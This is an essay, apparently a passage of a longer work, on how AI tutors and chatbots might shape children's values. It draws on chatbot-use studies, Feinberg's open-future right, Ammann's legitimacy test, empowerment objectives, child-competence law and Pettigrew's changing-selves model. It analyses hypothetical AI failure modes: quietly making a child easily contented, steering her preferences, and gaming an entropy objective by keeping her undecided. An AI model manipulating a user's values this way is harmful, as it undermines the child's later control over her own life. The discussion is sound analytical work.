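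Some children show signs of attachment to AI, but most still seem to treat chatbots more as tools than as friends. Hews reports that 20 per cent of young users, and 42 per cent of daily users, said it would be hard to give up AI for a month. But the Youth AI Safety Institute notes that only 15 per cent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed chatbots a lot, and that only 4 per cent of all the children chose ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, far fewer than chose YouTube.

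Lonely children use AI more, but this could be because loneliness leads them to it. Studies that follow the same people over time can help show which comes first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told KJZZ about a forthcoming study in which middle-school pupils who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they may not have been typical of the whole group.

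Neither study assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so something else, such as a family breakdown, could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by assigning some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games for three weeks, so it can separate the effect of the companion from that of a daily habit on a screen. A similar trial with children over a school year would be much more informative than another survey. Chatbots probably change some children's habits over months, but how much, and for how many children, is still uncertain.

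### Adult values

Nobody has direct evidence that an AI can change a child's adult values, because not enough time has passed. A child who was nine in 2023, when chatbots like ChatGPT were new, won't be 25 until 2039. Until then, people have to guess from twin studies, brief experiments and surveys, none of which measured an AI's effect on adult values.

My reading of these studies doesn't belong in a trial protocol, but they do suggest what a useful trial would need.

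Researchers could randomly assign schools to one of two versions of the same AI tutor. One version might suggest more group projects and tell more stories about helping people, while the other favoured individual projects and stories about independence. Human interviewers would measure the children's values at age 9, every year or two after that, and again at 25 or later, when most of them had left home. At 18, half of each group would lose access to the tutor. If the values of those who lost access drifted back while the others' didn't, the AI had been maintaining the change rather than making it permanent.

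The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If half the children dropped out, researchers would have to start with 3,200 in each group, and more still because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. By the time the results came in, nobody would be using that tutor any more. And if the tutor did shift values, the researchers would have changed the values of thousands of children to test whether it could.

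A cheaper study could compare schools that adopted an AI tutor in different years. It wouldn't require experimenting on children's values, but schools that adopt early may differ in other ways, such as serving richer families.

### Many children, few models

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would hardly be noticeable in Ana. Across a population, it would raise the share of people above the old average from 50 to about 54 per cent. In a country with ten million children, that is about 400,000 more people above the old average. An AI could have an effect like this even if nobody intended it and its objective didn't reward influence.

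Suppose a popular model slightly favours perseverance whenever a child asks about giving something up. A violin teacher may favour it too, but she has perhaps thirty pupils, and a nearby football coach may lean the other way. The model would push millions of children in the same direction. *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily* (Duffy, 2025) reports that more than half of American teenagers had used ChatGPT, far more than had used any other chatbot. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues worried that unintended biases in robots could affect children, and asked whether robots' recommendations would make people's choices converge.

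Children who use the same chatbot may not converge in their values as much as their shared use suggests, because it can give different children different answers, and children have shared textbooks and television programmes before. Researchers could already test part of the chatbot's influence by asking a model the same question thousands of times, as children of different ages and backgrounds might put it, and checking whether the answers lean one way. This wouldn't measure how much the answers change children's values.

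## Which influences on a child's values are legitimate?

Schools have always tried to teach children perseverance, so a popular chatbot that nudges millions of them towards it is doing much the same, even if it sounds sinister. Kanwal and Tran note that moral psychologists and political theorists treat teaching fairness, self-control and tolerance as a core job of institutions. Joseph Millum (2014) makes a similar point about parents in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Most people would criticise a couple who never tried to teach their daughter right from wrong, even if they explained that they wanted her to shape her own moral character.

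A ban on influencing children's values can't be the answer. An AI that obeyed one would have to say nothing when Ana asked whether it's all right to hit her brother, and she would get her answer from someone else.

Some influences are still clearly wrong, and we can't identify them from the scores that Ana's possible selves give their lives. We can also judge an influence by what it leaves her able to do later, or by how it works on her.

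### Rights held in trust

In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg reached this view by asking who holds which rights. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted, but only adults have rights that require the ability to choose, such as the free exercise of religion. Feinberg thought that children hold these adult rights "in trust". Other people must protect them until the child can use them, and can violate them long before that. For example, cutting off the legs of a two-month-old, who can't walk yet, would already violate the baby's right to walk freely down the street later in life.

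The trust can also protect a child from her own decisions. Suppose a fourteen-year-old wants to take lifelong religious vows. On Murdoch's view, she shouldn't necessarily be free to do so, even if she sincerely shares her community's beliefs, because she isn't old enough to make a commitment that would bind her as an adult.

Feinberg's right limits which of a child's options adults may close off, but leaves them plenty of room to influence her values. The political theorist William Galston objected that families can't help shaping their children, and Murdoch replies that Feinberg never denied it. He expected parents to make "every reasonable effort" to pass on their values by example and teaching. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the majority worried that two more years of school would influence the Amish children's religious future. Feinberg answered that the state should aim to let each child decide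 that future for herself, by exposing her to the largest and most random assortment of influences possible. Murdoch doubts that the exposure should be so broad and random. She might let a child hear a few racist opinions, if only to strengthen the child's more tolerant ones, but she sees no reason to give racism equal time.

An AI that respected an open future could therefore explain to Ana why her parents believe in God, and could argue for honesty, but it couldn't help her parents keep her from ever finding out that other people believe something else.

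### A circle in growing up

Feinberg defends the child's right to an open future on two grounds. An adult should determine her own life, and she will probably do best in a life that fulfils her own interests and talents. Both grounds seem circular.

Ana would already need values of her own to determine what sort of person she becomes, and she could only have chosen those values using still earlier ones. Similarly, her parents want her to have a fulfilling life that suits her interests, but they helped to create those interests when they gave her a violin at four. If they had given her a football, a different life might have suited her.

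Adults have a version of this problem too. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a dilemma about people who try to acquire new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person isn't really changing, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the change can be her own work.

Feinberg answers this problem by denying that a child ever starts from nothing or has to be fully formed before she can contribute to her own development. A baby has leanings, from heredity and her earliest surroundings, before anyone has thought about how to educate her. Her parents respond to these leanings and she responds to what they do. No stage is entirely her own doing, but her share grows over time. For example, Ana might hum everything she hears when she is three, so her parents buy her a violin. At seven she prefers film tunes to scales, and at nine she wants to stop.

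This account of how people grow up is believable, and it makes self-determination a matter of degree. But a child's early leanings are a doubtful guide to what parents should do. Millum points out that a lazy child still benefits from exercise, and a shy one from practice in talking to people.

An AI could also follow a child's leanings too closely. Suppose it notices that Ana, at four, slightly prefers rules to surprises, and it picks stories, games and friends to match for the next fourteen years. It has respected her preference at every stage, but she may still end up far more rigid than she would have been with a careless human nanny. If it has talked to her since she was a baby, it was also part of the early surroundings that produced the preference.

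Murdoch thinks Feinberg pays too little attention to the abilities a child needs to contribute, but she defends him against Shelley Burtt, who argues that parents may have a decisive influence on their children's values as long as they meet the children's developmental needs. Murdoch replies that learning to reason is one of those needs. A child who can't judge a way of life for herself is easier for the next persuasive person to recruit. So even an AI that taught Ana only excellent values would leave her badly protected if it never taught her to question anything.

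### Can every option stay open?

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Mills questions whether keeping a child's future open is possible or desirable. Suppose Ana's parents divide her afternoons equally among eight activities. She will reach eighteen as a beginner at all eight, and will have lost the chance to be really good at any of them. She will also have missed something as a child, because belonging to an orchestra or a team is most worthwhile for people who keep attending. Trying to keep everything open also costs her family money and tires them out.

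One reply is that options needn't stay equally open. In some passages, Feinberg objects only to closing "key options". An adult can live well without having had the chance to become a concert violinist, but it's much harder to live well without being able to read or to leave a marriage. Lotz (2006) takes this more modest view in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*. According to Millum, she concludes that parents should help provide a range of feasible and valuable options and the skills to think critically about them.

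Millum argues that Feinberg gives no way to decide which options are key. He distinguishes three readings of the child's right to an open future. The strong reading requires adults to keep open as many options as they can, the moderate reading requires them to keep open some reasonable range, and the weak reading protects only the child's ability to make decisions at all. Most people who cite Feinberg want the moderate reading. But Feinberg derives the child's rights from the adult's, and an adult is free to choose her hobbies as well as her husband. Nothing in that freedom ranks one choice above the other, so the argument leads to the strong reading.

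The strong reading has odd results. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people it baptised as babies. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's daughter at home for free, and Graeme refuses. He has closed an option she would have had as an adult, but hardly anyone would say that he violated her rights. If the right also required adults to provide options, they would have to pay for every eighteen-year-old to have the means to publish a newspaper and broadcast on television, since free political speech includes both.

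Millum also thinks the arguments for the right fail. Cutting off a baby's legs is a bad example because it is already an assault. It also destroys a whole ability, which is different from removing some of the places she might walk to. Similarly, everyone has a right to own property, but this doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house.

He then argues against the idea that adults must already respect a child's future autonomy. Suppose Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but today he says yes. Bailu may take the pen, because respecting people means respecting what they decide at the time. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so there is no decision to respect.

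The pen example shows that a future wish doesn't override a competent present one. But future wishes may still count when there is no competent present wish. Suppose Ana's parents sign a contract today that allows a neighbour to lock her in his house when she is thirty. Her parents seem to wrong her by signing it, even though nobody has overruled a decision of hers yet. This reply supports protecting the freedoms that other people would have to respect when she is grown. It doesn't show that her parents owe her music lessons, since failing to teach a child the oboe doesn't violate anybody's freedom later.

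Millum accepts that parents should leave a child a decent range of options, but he argues that people have to work out what is decent from the child's interests and other moral considerations, not from her right to an open future. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he further argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind, only the child's interests and other familiar rights. This is disappointing for anyone designing an AI, because the open future looked like a rule the AI could follow without its designers having to decide what a good upbringing is. People can still agree, without deriving it from a principle, that reading matters more than eligibility for Graeme's local sect.

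A bigger gap for an AI is that the right doesn't cover the shaping of preferences. Adults' autonomy rights don't forbid other people to change what they want. You may put a friend off whisky by explaining that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer, but you may not hypnotise him without his consent. Millum says the hypnosis is wrong because of how it works. Brainwashing a child is also wrong, because it stunts her ability to think, but the right to keep her options open adds nothing to that reason. If an AI made Ana easily contented, she could still have every option at eighteen but not want most of them.

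### Did the child have a hand in the change?

Nora Ammann, who studies AI alignment, proposes judging whether a change in a person's values is legitimate by the process that produced it, whatever one thinks of the new values. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where people can accept that a government came to power properly and still dislike its policies. The main criteria are how far the person determined the change herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening.

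Ammann's examples concern people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but Elsa had little control over how. Finley's case is harder to classify. A recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another until he or she becomes obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz either, and the company behind the system profits from people who can't stop watching.

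An AI can also do wrong by preventing a legitimate change. Ammann worries about systems that take a person's recorded values and serve them ever more efficiently. If an AI learned when Ana was six that she liked music, and has suggested only musical hobbies since, it has followed her preferences the whole time. Yet she may never find out that she would have loved chemistry.

The account fits adults fairly well, but Ammann offers it as a starting point and names parenting and education among the cases it still needs to cover. A newborn determines nothing about how her values change. A toddler doesn't choose her first language, or the lesson that other children's toys belong to them. Elsa went to the cult on her own, whereas most children don't choose to start school. If legitimacy depends on self-determination at the time, nearly every influence in early childhood is illegitimate.

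One way to adapt the test is to ask whether the child had as much control as she could use at her age. A three-year-old can push a book away, and a nine-year-old can tell the AI to stop going on about perseverance. The AI should usually stop when they do. This test rules out much pestering, but it would also let a reluctant six-year-old stop learning to read.

It seems better to also consider how an influence affects the child's later control over her values. A girl who learns to read can check what adults tell her and find out about lives that nobody in her town leads. Training in unquestioning obedience has the opposite effect. On this view, adults may shape a small child's values without her agreement if this leaves her better able to examine and revise them, and they should give her more control as she becomes capable of it. This extends the idea of the open future from the child's options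 to her values, which Millum found it did not address. It also fits Feinberg's picture of a child who plays a growing part in shaping herself.

The adapted test isn't neutral. Parents who believe that their daughter must never doubt the faith will think it protects the wrong thing. It also requires predicting what Ana will be able to do, which is difficult but doesn't require guessing whether she will be a violinist. And because the test depends on what the adult Ana can do rather than what she approves of, her upbringing doesn't pass just because it made her grateful for it.

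### Steering how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran call their proposal constructive alignment. They expect AI to influence people's values anyway, so they want designers to govern how preferences develop, as well as making AI match the preferences people already have.

They argue in part that people construct preferences by acting on them. After making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain, as many of a child's are. Even a neutral question from an AI can therefore influence a child. If it asks Ana to pick between football and the violin, she may come to prefer the one she picks because she picked it.

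Their model tracks the person's beliefs as well as her preferences. It also separates the AI's actions from the "interaction structure", which covers how the AI presents information and asks for answers. Designers and institutions control this structure, so the separation helps to show who is responsible for what. For example, an AI tutor may choose to praise Ana for practising, but it is the company that chose to have the app show a 112-day streak that will vanish when she misses a day.

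The AI then looks for whatever it estimates will make the person's life go best, within several limits. Some cap how far and how fast it moves Ana's values, or require that she can endorse the result, but these do little to stop an AI from making her easily contented. Another limit, inner coherence, restricts conflict within one person. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and broad values. Ana might want the afternoon off, hope to pass her exam, think of herself as a musician, and care about not letting her father down. The model measures how strongly these layers disagree at each moment, adds up the disagreement over time, and forbids plans that push the total above some tolerance.

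This sounds helpful for an overworked adult, but it could go wrong for children, because a lot of growing up consists of this kind of conflict. A fourteen-year-old who has begun to doubt her family's religion may spend two years with her identity and values in conflict. An AI with a low tolerance for conflict would have a reason to help her resolve it quickly, and the quickest way may be to return to her old beliefs. A person who wants very little will also have few conflicts, so the contented Ana does well by this measure too.

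The most promising limit on influencing a child is still to protect her ability to shape her own future while the AI is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran call this empowerment under uncertainty. They add that the AI must look beyond her external options and also avoid narrowing what she could come to believe and value. This is close to the adapted version of Ammann's test.

Kanwal and Tran also argue that the requirements should get stricter as a system's influence grows. A spelling app that a child uses for ten minutes a week may not need to meet any of them, but an AI that remembers her whole childhood would need the strongest guarantees.

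### Counting what a child can reach

Some researchers have tried to turn "keep her options open" into something a computer can calculate. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) propose that one agent can help another, without knowing what the other wants, by giving it more choice. Most goals are easier to achieve when there are many ways forward, so widening someone's options will usually help, whatever she wants. They admit that this isn't guaranteed to help.

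Their simplest measure counts the different situations the person could be in after a certain number of steps. A second measure also takes account of how likely she is to end up in each. If *p(s)* is the chance that she reaches situation *s*, her choice is

−Σ *p(s)* log₂ *p(s)*

Entropy measures how much choice the child has. It is high when she might end up in many different places and none is much likelier than the rest. The AI picks the plan that gives her the most choice in total over time, usually counting later choice somewhat less.

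One of their tests takes place on a small grid. A program called the leader must go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no information about the apple and no reward for it, but the leader can reach more squares when the door is open. In three kinds of test environment, helpers trained this way did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The researchers also had to subtract the variety that came from the helper's own movements, because otherwise the helper could have raised its score by moving around. Similarly, an AI that enrolled Ana in a random new club every month would make her life more varied without giving her any more say in it.

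This objective is attractive for children because an AI pursuing it needn't predict whether Ana will be a violinist, and would have good reason to teach her to read, swim and speak to strangers. The count is more or less a formula for Feinberg's right to an open future, on Millum's strong reading, and it has the same trouble ranking options.

Ten toys on a shelf can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If each order counts as a separate situation, lowering the shelf to where a toddler can reach it gives her more options than most of her education will. Designers can tell the AI to ignore the order of the toys, but then they are deciding which differences matter, just as someone had to decide which of Feinberg's options were key.

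The objective is also bad at letting people use the options it gives them. Researchers have built systems that help a pilot fly by increasing the pilot's control over where the craft can go. When these systems gave that control too much weight, they kept the craft hovering while the pilot was trying to land. An AI might likewise discourage Ana from joining the orchestra because rehearsals would take up her Saturdays.

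The entropy version has a further problem with commitment. Suppose that at eighteen Ana could lead four different lives. If she is equally likely to choose each, she has 2 bits of choice under the formula. If she has discovered that she loves chemistry, and there is a 97 per cent chance she will study it and a 1 per cent chance of each of the others, she has about 0.24 bits. All four lives are still available, but her score has fallen because she knows what she wants. An AI that could affect her values would therefore score better by keeping her undecided. It could even make her like all four lives equally, so that she picks more or less at random and scores 2 bits again. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking the leader's way of choosing as given, but nobody can do that with a nine-year-old.

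There are also options that a child shouldn't have. A box of matches lets a toddler bring about many situations that were out of reach before. Looking further ahead helps, since a toddler who burns the house down will have fewer options next year, and Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that staying alive is part of being able to reach many future states. But the answer then depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If it looks only five minutes ahead, it will probably count the matches as a benefit. The AI also has to consider how the matches affect her brother's options.

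Later work addresses some of this. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This suits the toddler better, because she can start a fire but can't use one to achieve much. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next, for ignoring people's limited rationality and the question of how to combine several people's interests. Matches are dangerous for a two-year-old mostly because of her limited rationality. A measure that took this into account could credit a child with the powers she can use sensibly, though someone would still have to decide what counts as sensible.

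### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four influences an AI might have on a child, to show how far the tests agree. "Self-determination" means Ammann's test with the child's later abilities included.

| Influence | Open future | Self-determination | Constructive alignment | Choice maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching her to read | Requires it | Allows it, even if she is reluctant | Allows it | Strongly favours it |
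| Raising her in a faith | Allows it if she can leave | Allows it if she can question it | Depends on the baseline | Depends on how options count |
| Praising persistence | Allows it | Depends on whether she can see it and resist it | Allows small shifts | Favours the skills, may oppose the commitment |
| Making her easily contented | No clear objection | Forbids it | Forbids it only if empowerment covers her values | May even reward it |

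Reading is clearly a legitimate influence, and a test of legitimacy that couldn't approve of it would be useless. Reading changes children's values a great deal, since books are full of other people's values, but it also lets children compare those values and reject some. Under constructive alignment, the influence of an AI that teaches a child to read looks large compared with a childhood without reading but small compared with a childhood with an ordinary teacher, which is the more sensible comparison.

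Whether religious influence is legitimate depends largely on what the child could do if she stopped believing. An AI may teach her the prayers and tell her the stories, as a grandmother would, and answer honestly when she asks whether everybody believes them. But a faith may formally allow her to leave when she can't do so safely. If her whole family would stop speaking to her, she could leave only by accepting serious harm.

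A religious childhood creates some options and closes others, so counting options doesn't settle the matter. It is hard for someone who grew up Amish to become a computer programmer, and about as hard for a programmer's child to become Amish. Most people would still say that the wider society offers more, and they are probably right, but that judgment depends on how much the options are worth as well as how many there are.

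Persistence is harder, because the same sentence can be a good influence or a bad one. "You really stuck at that" is a kind thing to say to Ana when she has finally learned a difficult piece she chose. If the AI says it whenever she mentions football, it is working against a decision she is trying to make. Nobody could tell the difference from a single conversation, so anyone checking the AI would have to look at several months of conversations to see when it gives praise. Persistence helps people carry out their own plans, but a child who can't quit anything has lost some control over her life, so the AI should also be willing to praise Ana for giving something up sensibly.

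None of these tests would detect a small push that every child receives if they are applied to one child at a time. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that AI tools improve individuals' creative work but make the group's work less diverse. Similarly, if an AI encouraged every child to persevere, each might be slightly better off, but a country could still end up with too few people who know when to stop.

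The tests differ most clearly on whether the AI may make Ana easily contented. It could do so without taking away any of her options, telling her anything false or leaving her with regrets. This influence still fails the adapted test, because people usually discover that they want a different life by being dissatisfied with their own, and the AI would have removed most of her ability to be dissatisfied.

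Teaching a child to be content can be legitimate. Buddhist and Stoic families have taught contentment as a virtue for thousands of years, using arguments and examples that a teenager can find unconvincing, as many do. An AI could offer Ana the same arguments, and if she thought them over and became a Stoic at sixteen, there would be little to object to. It would be different if the AI spent her childhood trying whatever made her easier to please and keeping what worked, because she would have had no arguments to consider or reject.

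## How should the answer change with age?

An AI that gives Ana more control as she becomes able to use it needs some idea of how much she should have at nine and at fourteen. Few people dispute that a baby's wishes can't decide much, or that a woman of thirty may sell her violin whatever her parents or her AI think. For the years in between, the AI needs a schedule, a rule for how the weight of Ana's present wish changes as she grows up.

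### Four schedules

The simplest schedule is a fixed age. Adults' judgement might prevail until Ana turns eighteen, and her own wishes from then on. This rule is easy to understand, and a birth certificate is enough to prove her age. But it treats Ana very differently from one day to the next, even though she has barely changed.

A sliding scale gives Ana's wish a little more weight each year. This fits how children develop. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* describes competence as a skill that grows gradually with age. A sliding scale also suits an AI that adds up weighted preferences, since it can give Ana's wish a weight of 30 per cent. But whether Ana has a violin lesson on Tuesday is a yes-or-no choice, so there is some weight at which her wish starts to win. The scale therefore sets a fixed age for that choice without stating it.

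Another schedule sets a different age for each kind of decision, as American law does for driving, voting and buying alcohol. Ana might control her hobbies at nine, her religion at fourteen and her savings at eighteen. Somebody then has to decide which kind each decision is. The violin could count as a hobby, part of her education or the start of a career, and parents who wanted to keep control of it would classify it as education.

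Under the last schedule, the more harm a bad choice could do, the more understanding a child has to show before her choice stands. Ana could pick her own sandwiches at four, but she would need to understand much more to refuse chemotherapy. This seems sensible, but the stakes often depend on which answer the child gives. If a doctor recommends a safe and necessary operation, agreeing is low-risk and refusing is dangerous. A twelve-year-old could therefore understand enough to say yes but not enough to say no, and she would get her way only when she agreed with the doctor. An AI also needs a view of what is good for Ana before it can judge the stakes. If it thinks music matters a lot, it will require more understanding from her before it lets her stop.

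### What the law asks for

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every country has ratified but the United States has not, comes closest to a sliding scale. Article 5 protects parents' right to guide their child, but only "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Article 12 allows any child who can form her own views to express them on matters that affect her, and requires adults to give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

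So Ana has a right to an opinion about the violin long before she has a right to decide. The Convention doesn't specify how much weight a child's views should get at each age. Lawyers read "evolving capacities" either as a limit on what children may do until they are ready or as a requirement that adults help them get ready. An AI that only measured Ana's abilities would satisfy the first reading, but it might not help her develop those abilities, as the second requires.

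English law has a test for when a child may decide alone. In *Gillick* (1985), Victoria Gillick, a mother, challenged government advice that doctors could sometimes give girls under sixteen contraception without their parents' consent. She lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Scarman wrote that the parents' right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to make up her own mind on the matter. The test applies to each decision separately and requires more understanding when the stakes are higher, so a fourteen-year-old could meet it for treatment of a sprained wrist but fail it for heart surgery.

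In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia who had refused it. The test has since been one-sided, because English courts are much readier to accept a young person's agreement to treatment than a refusal.

Two English legal scholars tried to say what such rules are for. In 1994 John Eekelaar proposed "dynamic self-determinism". Adults often can't tell in advance what will be best for a child, so they should make decisions they can revise and let the child's responses influence the outcome more and more. The aim is for her to reach adulthood with the best possible chance of choosing her own goals. Eekelaar would probably have Ana take a term off and then look at the question again. His approach relies on a child meeting a reasonable variety of people and ideas, since otherwise her responses will mostly reflect whoever surrounds her. If one AI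 provides most of that variety, it may gain some of the influence meant for the child.

Michael Freeman called his view "liberal paternalism". He asked what people would want adults to have protected them from as children, assuming that they wanted to grow up able to run their own lives. They would want protection from choices that would do serious and lasting damage to that ability, such as refusing to learn to read, but not from every mistake, because people also need the freedom to make some. Freeman would probably let Ana give up the violin, even if that were a mistake.

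Under Freeman's test, adults may overrule a child only to prevent lasting damage, so a schedule of weights by age is less important. Nobody needs to know whether Ana's wish about the violin deserves 30 or 40 per cent of the weight. The test is harder to apply when her parents think that music itself is part of being able to run one's own life.

### When do children decide as well as adults?

In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave hypothetical treatment decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 and scored their answers against four legal standards of competence. *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001) recounts that the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but their preferences were about as reasonable as everyone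 else's.

A nine-year-old like Ana could therefore be competent by one standard and not by another. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the evidence on children's capacities "fragile", and that evidence included Weithorn and Campbell's study. Fourteen-year-olds who reason well about an imaginary illness may do worse when they are ill themselves.

Billick and colleagues questioned real patients, asking 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18 such things as why they had come to the doctor and what their medicine would do. All but two scored as competent, so the test doesn't help set an age for competence. The pass mark came from research on adults in psychiatric hospitals, and Billick and colleagues acknowledge that children may need a different one.

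Hein, Troost and colleagues ran a larger study, *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, with 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for real medical research. Between 2012 and 2014, they interviewed the patients about whether to take part, to test whether they understood the research, saw how it would affect them, could reason about it and could express a choice. Competence was unlikely below age 9.6 and probable above 11.2, and the best single cutoff was 10.4.

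A cutoff at age 10.4 would still misclassify about 29 of the 161 children. Roughly 19 competent children were younger than that, and about 10 children who weren't competent were older. The study's results also may not apply to the violin, because agreeing to a drug trial means understanding things like placebos, while Ana has had five years of violin lessons and knows what they are like.

Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015), in *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, used the same patients to study what else affected competence. Age explained about 56 per cent of the variation in competence, and intelligence another 13 per cent. The risk and complexity of the research made no clear difference once they had allowed for the child's age, intelligence and background.

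This is weak evidence against a standard that rises with the stakes, because only 16 of the 161 children faced a decision that the researchers classed as high-risk. People can also favour a rising standard without thinking that danger makes children less able. They may think that an 80 per cent chance that a child understands a decision is enough to let her choose her own sandwich, but not enough to let her make a choice that risks her life.

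### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured reasoning ability with tests of memory and verbal fluency. Their measures of self-restraint included whether people would wait for a larger reward, how long they paused before starting a puzzle, and how well they said they resisted their friends' influence.

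Icenogle and colleagues found that reasoning ability reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint was still developing after 18. They therefore recommend two legal ages. The age might be 16 for decisions people can make calmly and without pressure, and 18 or older for those made in a hurry, in excitement or in front of friends.

The two ages help explain an apparent contradiction. The American Psychological Association once told the U.S. Supreme Court that teenagers were mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents. It later argued that they were too immature to face the death penalty. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that these positions contradicted each other. They are consistent if a girl can usually think over a medical decision with a doctor, while teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and in groups.

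The evidence for sixteen is better than the evidence for any particular later age. Across the whole sample, self-restraint kept rising steadily up to 30, with no obvious point to draw a line. Icenogle and colleagues also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up. In Jordan and Kenya, self-restraint showed no clear trend with age. Even in the full sample, the age trend explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in self-restraint, so age is a poor guide to how well a particular person controls herself.

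An AI could also affect whether a child makes a decision calmly or in the heat of the moment. If Ana announces in tears after Tuesday's lesson that she is giving up the violin, the AI could suggest talking about it on Saturday, once she has calmed down. This would help her, provided the AI also slows her down when she is excited about the violin.

### Adding up Ana's past, present and future

Even if researchers knew exactly what a typical eleven-year-old can do, an AI would still have to turn that knowledge into weights for the child's preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew works out a way for adults to weigh values that change over time. He treats a person as a group of selves, one for each stage of life, and has the present self decide for the group.

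One of Pettigrew's examples is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but recently lost interest and now wants to study physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. Pettigrew thinks her old wish may still count, especially if an earlier self made sacrifices that benefit her now, though many philosophers would say it no longer does.

In his theory, she should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

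V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ · Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here *s* is one way things might turn out, including how her values develop, and P(s) is how likely she thinks it is if she chooses *a*. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how much her self at time *i* values the result, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight. The weights for each *s* add up to 1, so the sum averages over her selves, then over the ways her life might go. It assumes the selves' scores are on the same scale, which is as hard to establish for Blandine as it was for the different women Ana might become.

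Pettigrew finds very few rules for setting the weights. In a shorter version, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he suggests that people owe their future selves some weight because present decisions affect them, but that this still permits many different weightings. That poses little difficulty for an adult like Blandine, who can set her own weights, but if a nine-year-old's weights are equally open, somebody else will set them for her.

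Pettigrew's sum also covers only one person's selves, so applying it to a child means adding a term for her parents. Suppose stopping the violin scores 0, and continuing scores −6 by Ana's present wish, 5 by her parents' wish and 4 by her projected adult values. For simplicity, these scores stay the same as she grows up, and her past selves have no weight.

| Ana's age | Weight of present wish | Weight of parents' wish | Weight of projected adult values | Score for continuing |
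|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −3.95 |

At age five, for example, the score is 0.1 × (−6) + 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.5, so the AI supports continuing. At sixteen, it supports stopping.

These weights are invented, and no study could show that they are right, but their exact values hardly matter at five and sixteen. With these scores, Ana has to continue if her own wish has less than 40 per cent of the weight, and she can stop if it has more than about 45 per cent, however the rest is divided. Most people would give a five-year-old's wish less weight than that range and a sixteen-year-old's more.

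When Ana is eleven, small changes in the weights can reverse the result. If the designers move just 0.03 from her parents to Ana, the score falls from 0.25 to −0.08 and she can stop. She can also stop if they keep the original weights but lower the adult Ana's score from 4 to 3, and that score is a guess, because she might become a violinist or a footballer. An AI that presented 0.25 as the answer would be claiming far more precision than it had. It would do better to treat the question as undecided at this age and look for a compromise, such as one lesson a week instead of two.

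The AI gives Ana's projected adult values less weight as she grows up, but one of Pettigrew's own ideas suggests it should give them more. He thinks people have reason to give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values, and Ana has much more in common with her thirty-year-old self at sixteen than at five. The forecast of her adult values also improves as she gets older, so the AI gives them the most weight when she is five and the forecast is least reliable.

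A small weight on the future adult's preferences is defensible at sixteen, because a girl of that age can think about her own future. Her present wish already takes account of much of what the adult would care about, and a large separate weight would count it twice. The weight of 0.4 at age five is harder to defend for something like the violin. It makes more sense for dental care and reading, because nearly all the adults she could become will agree about them.

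### Can a child bind her older self?

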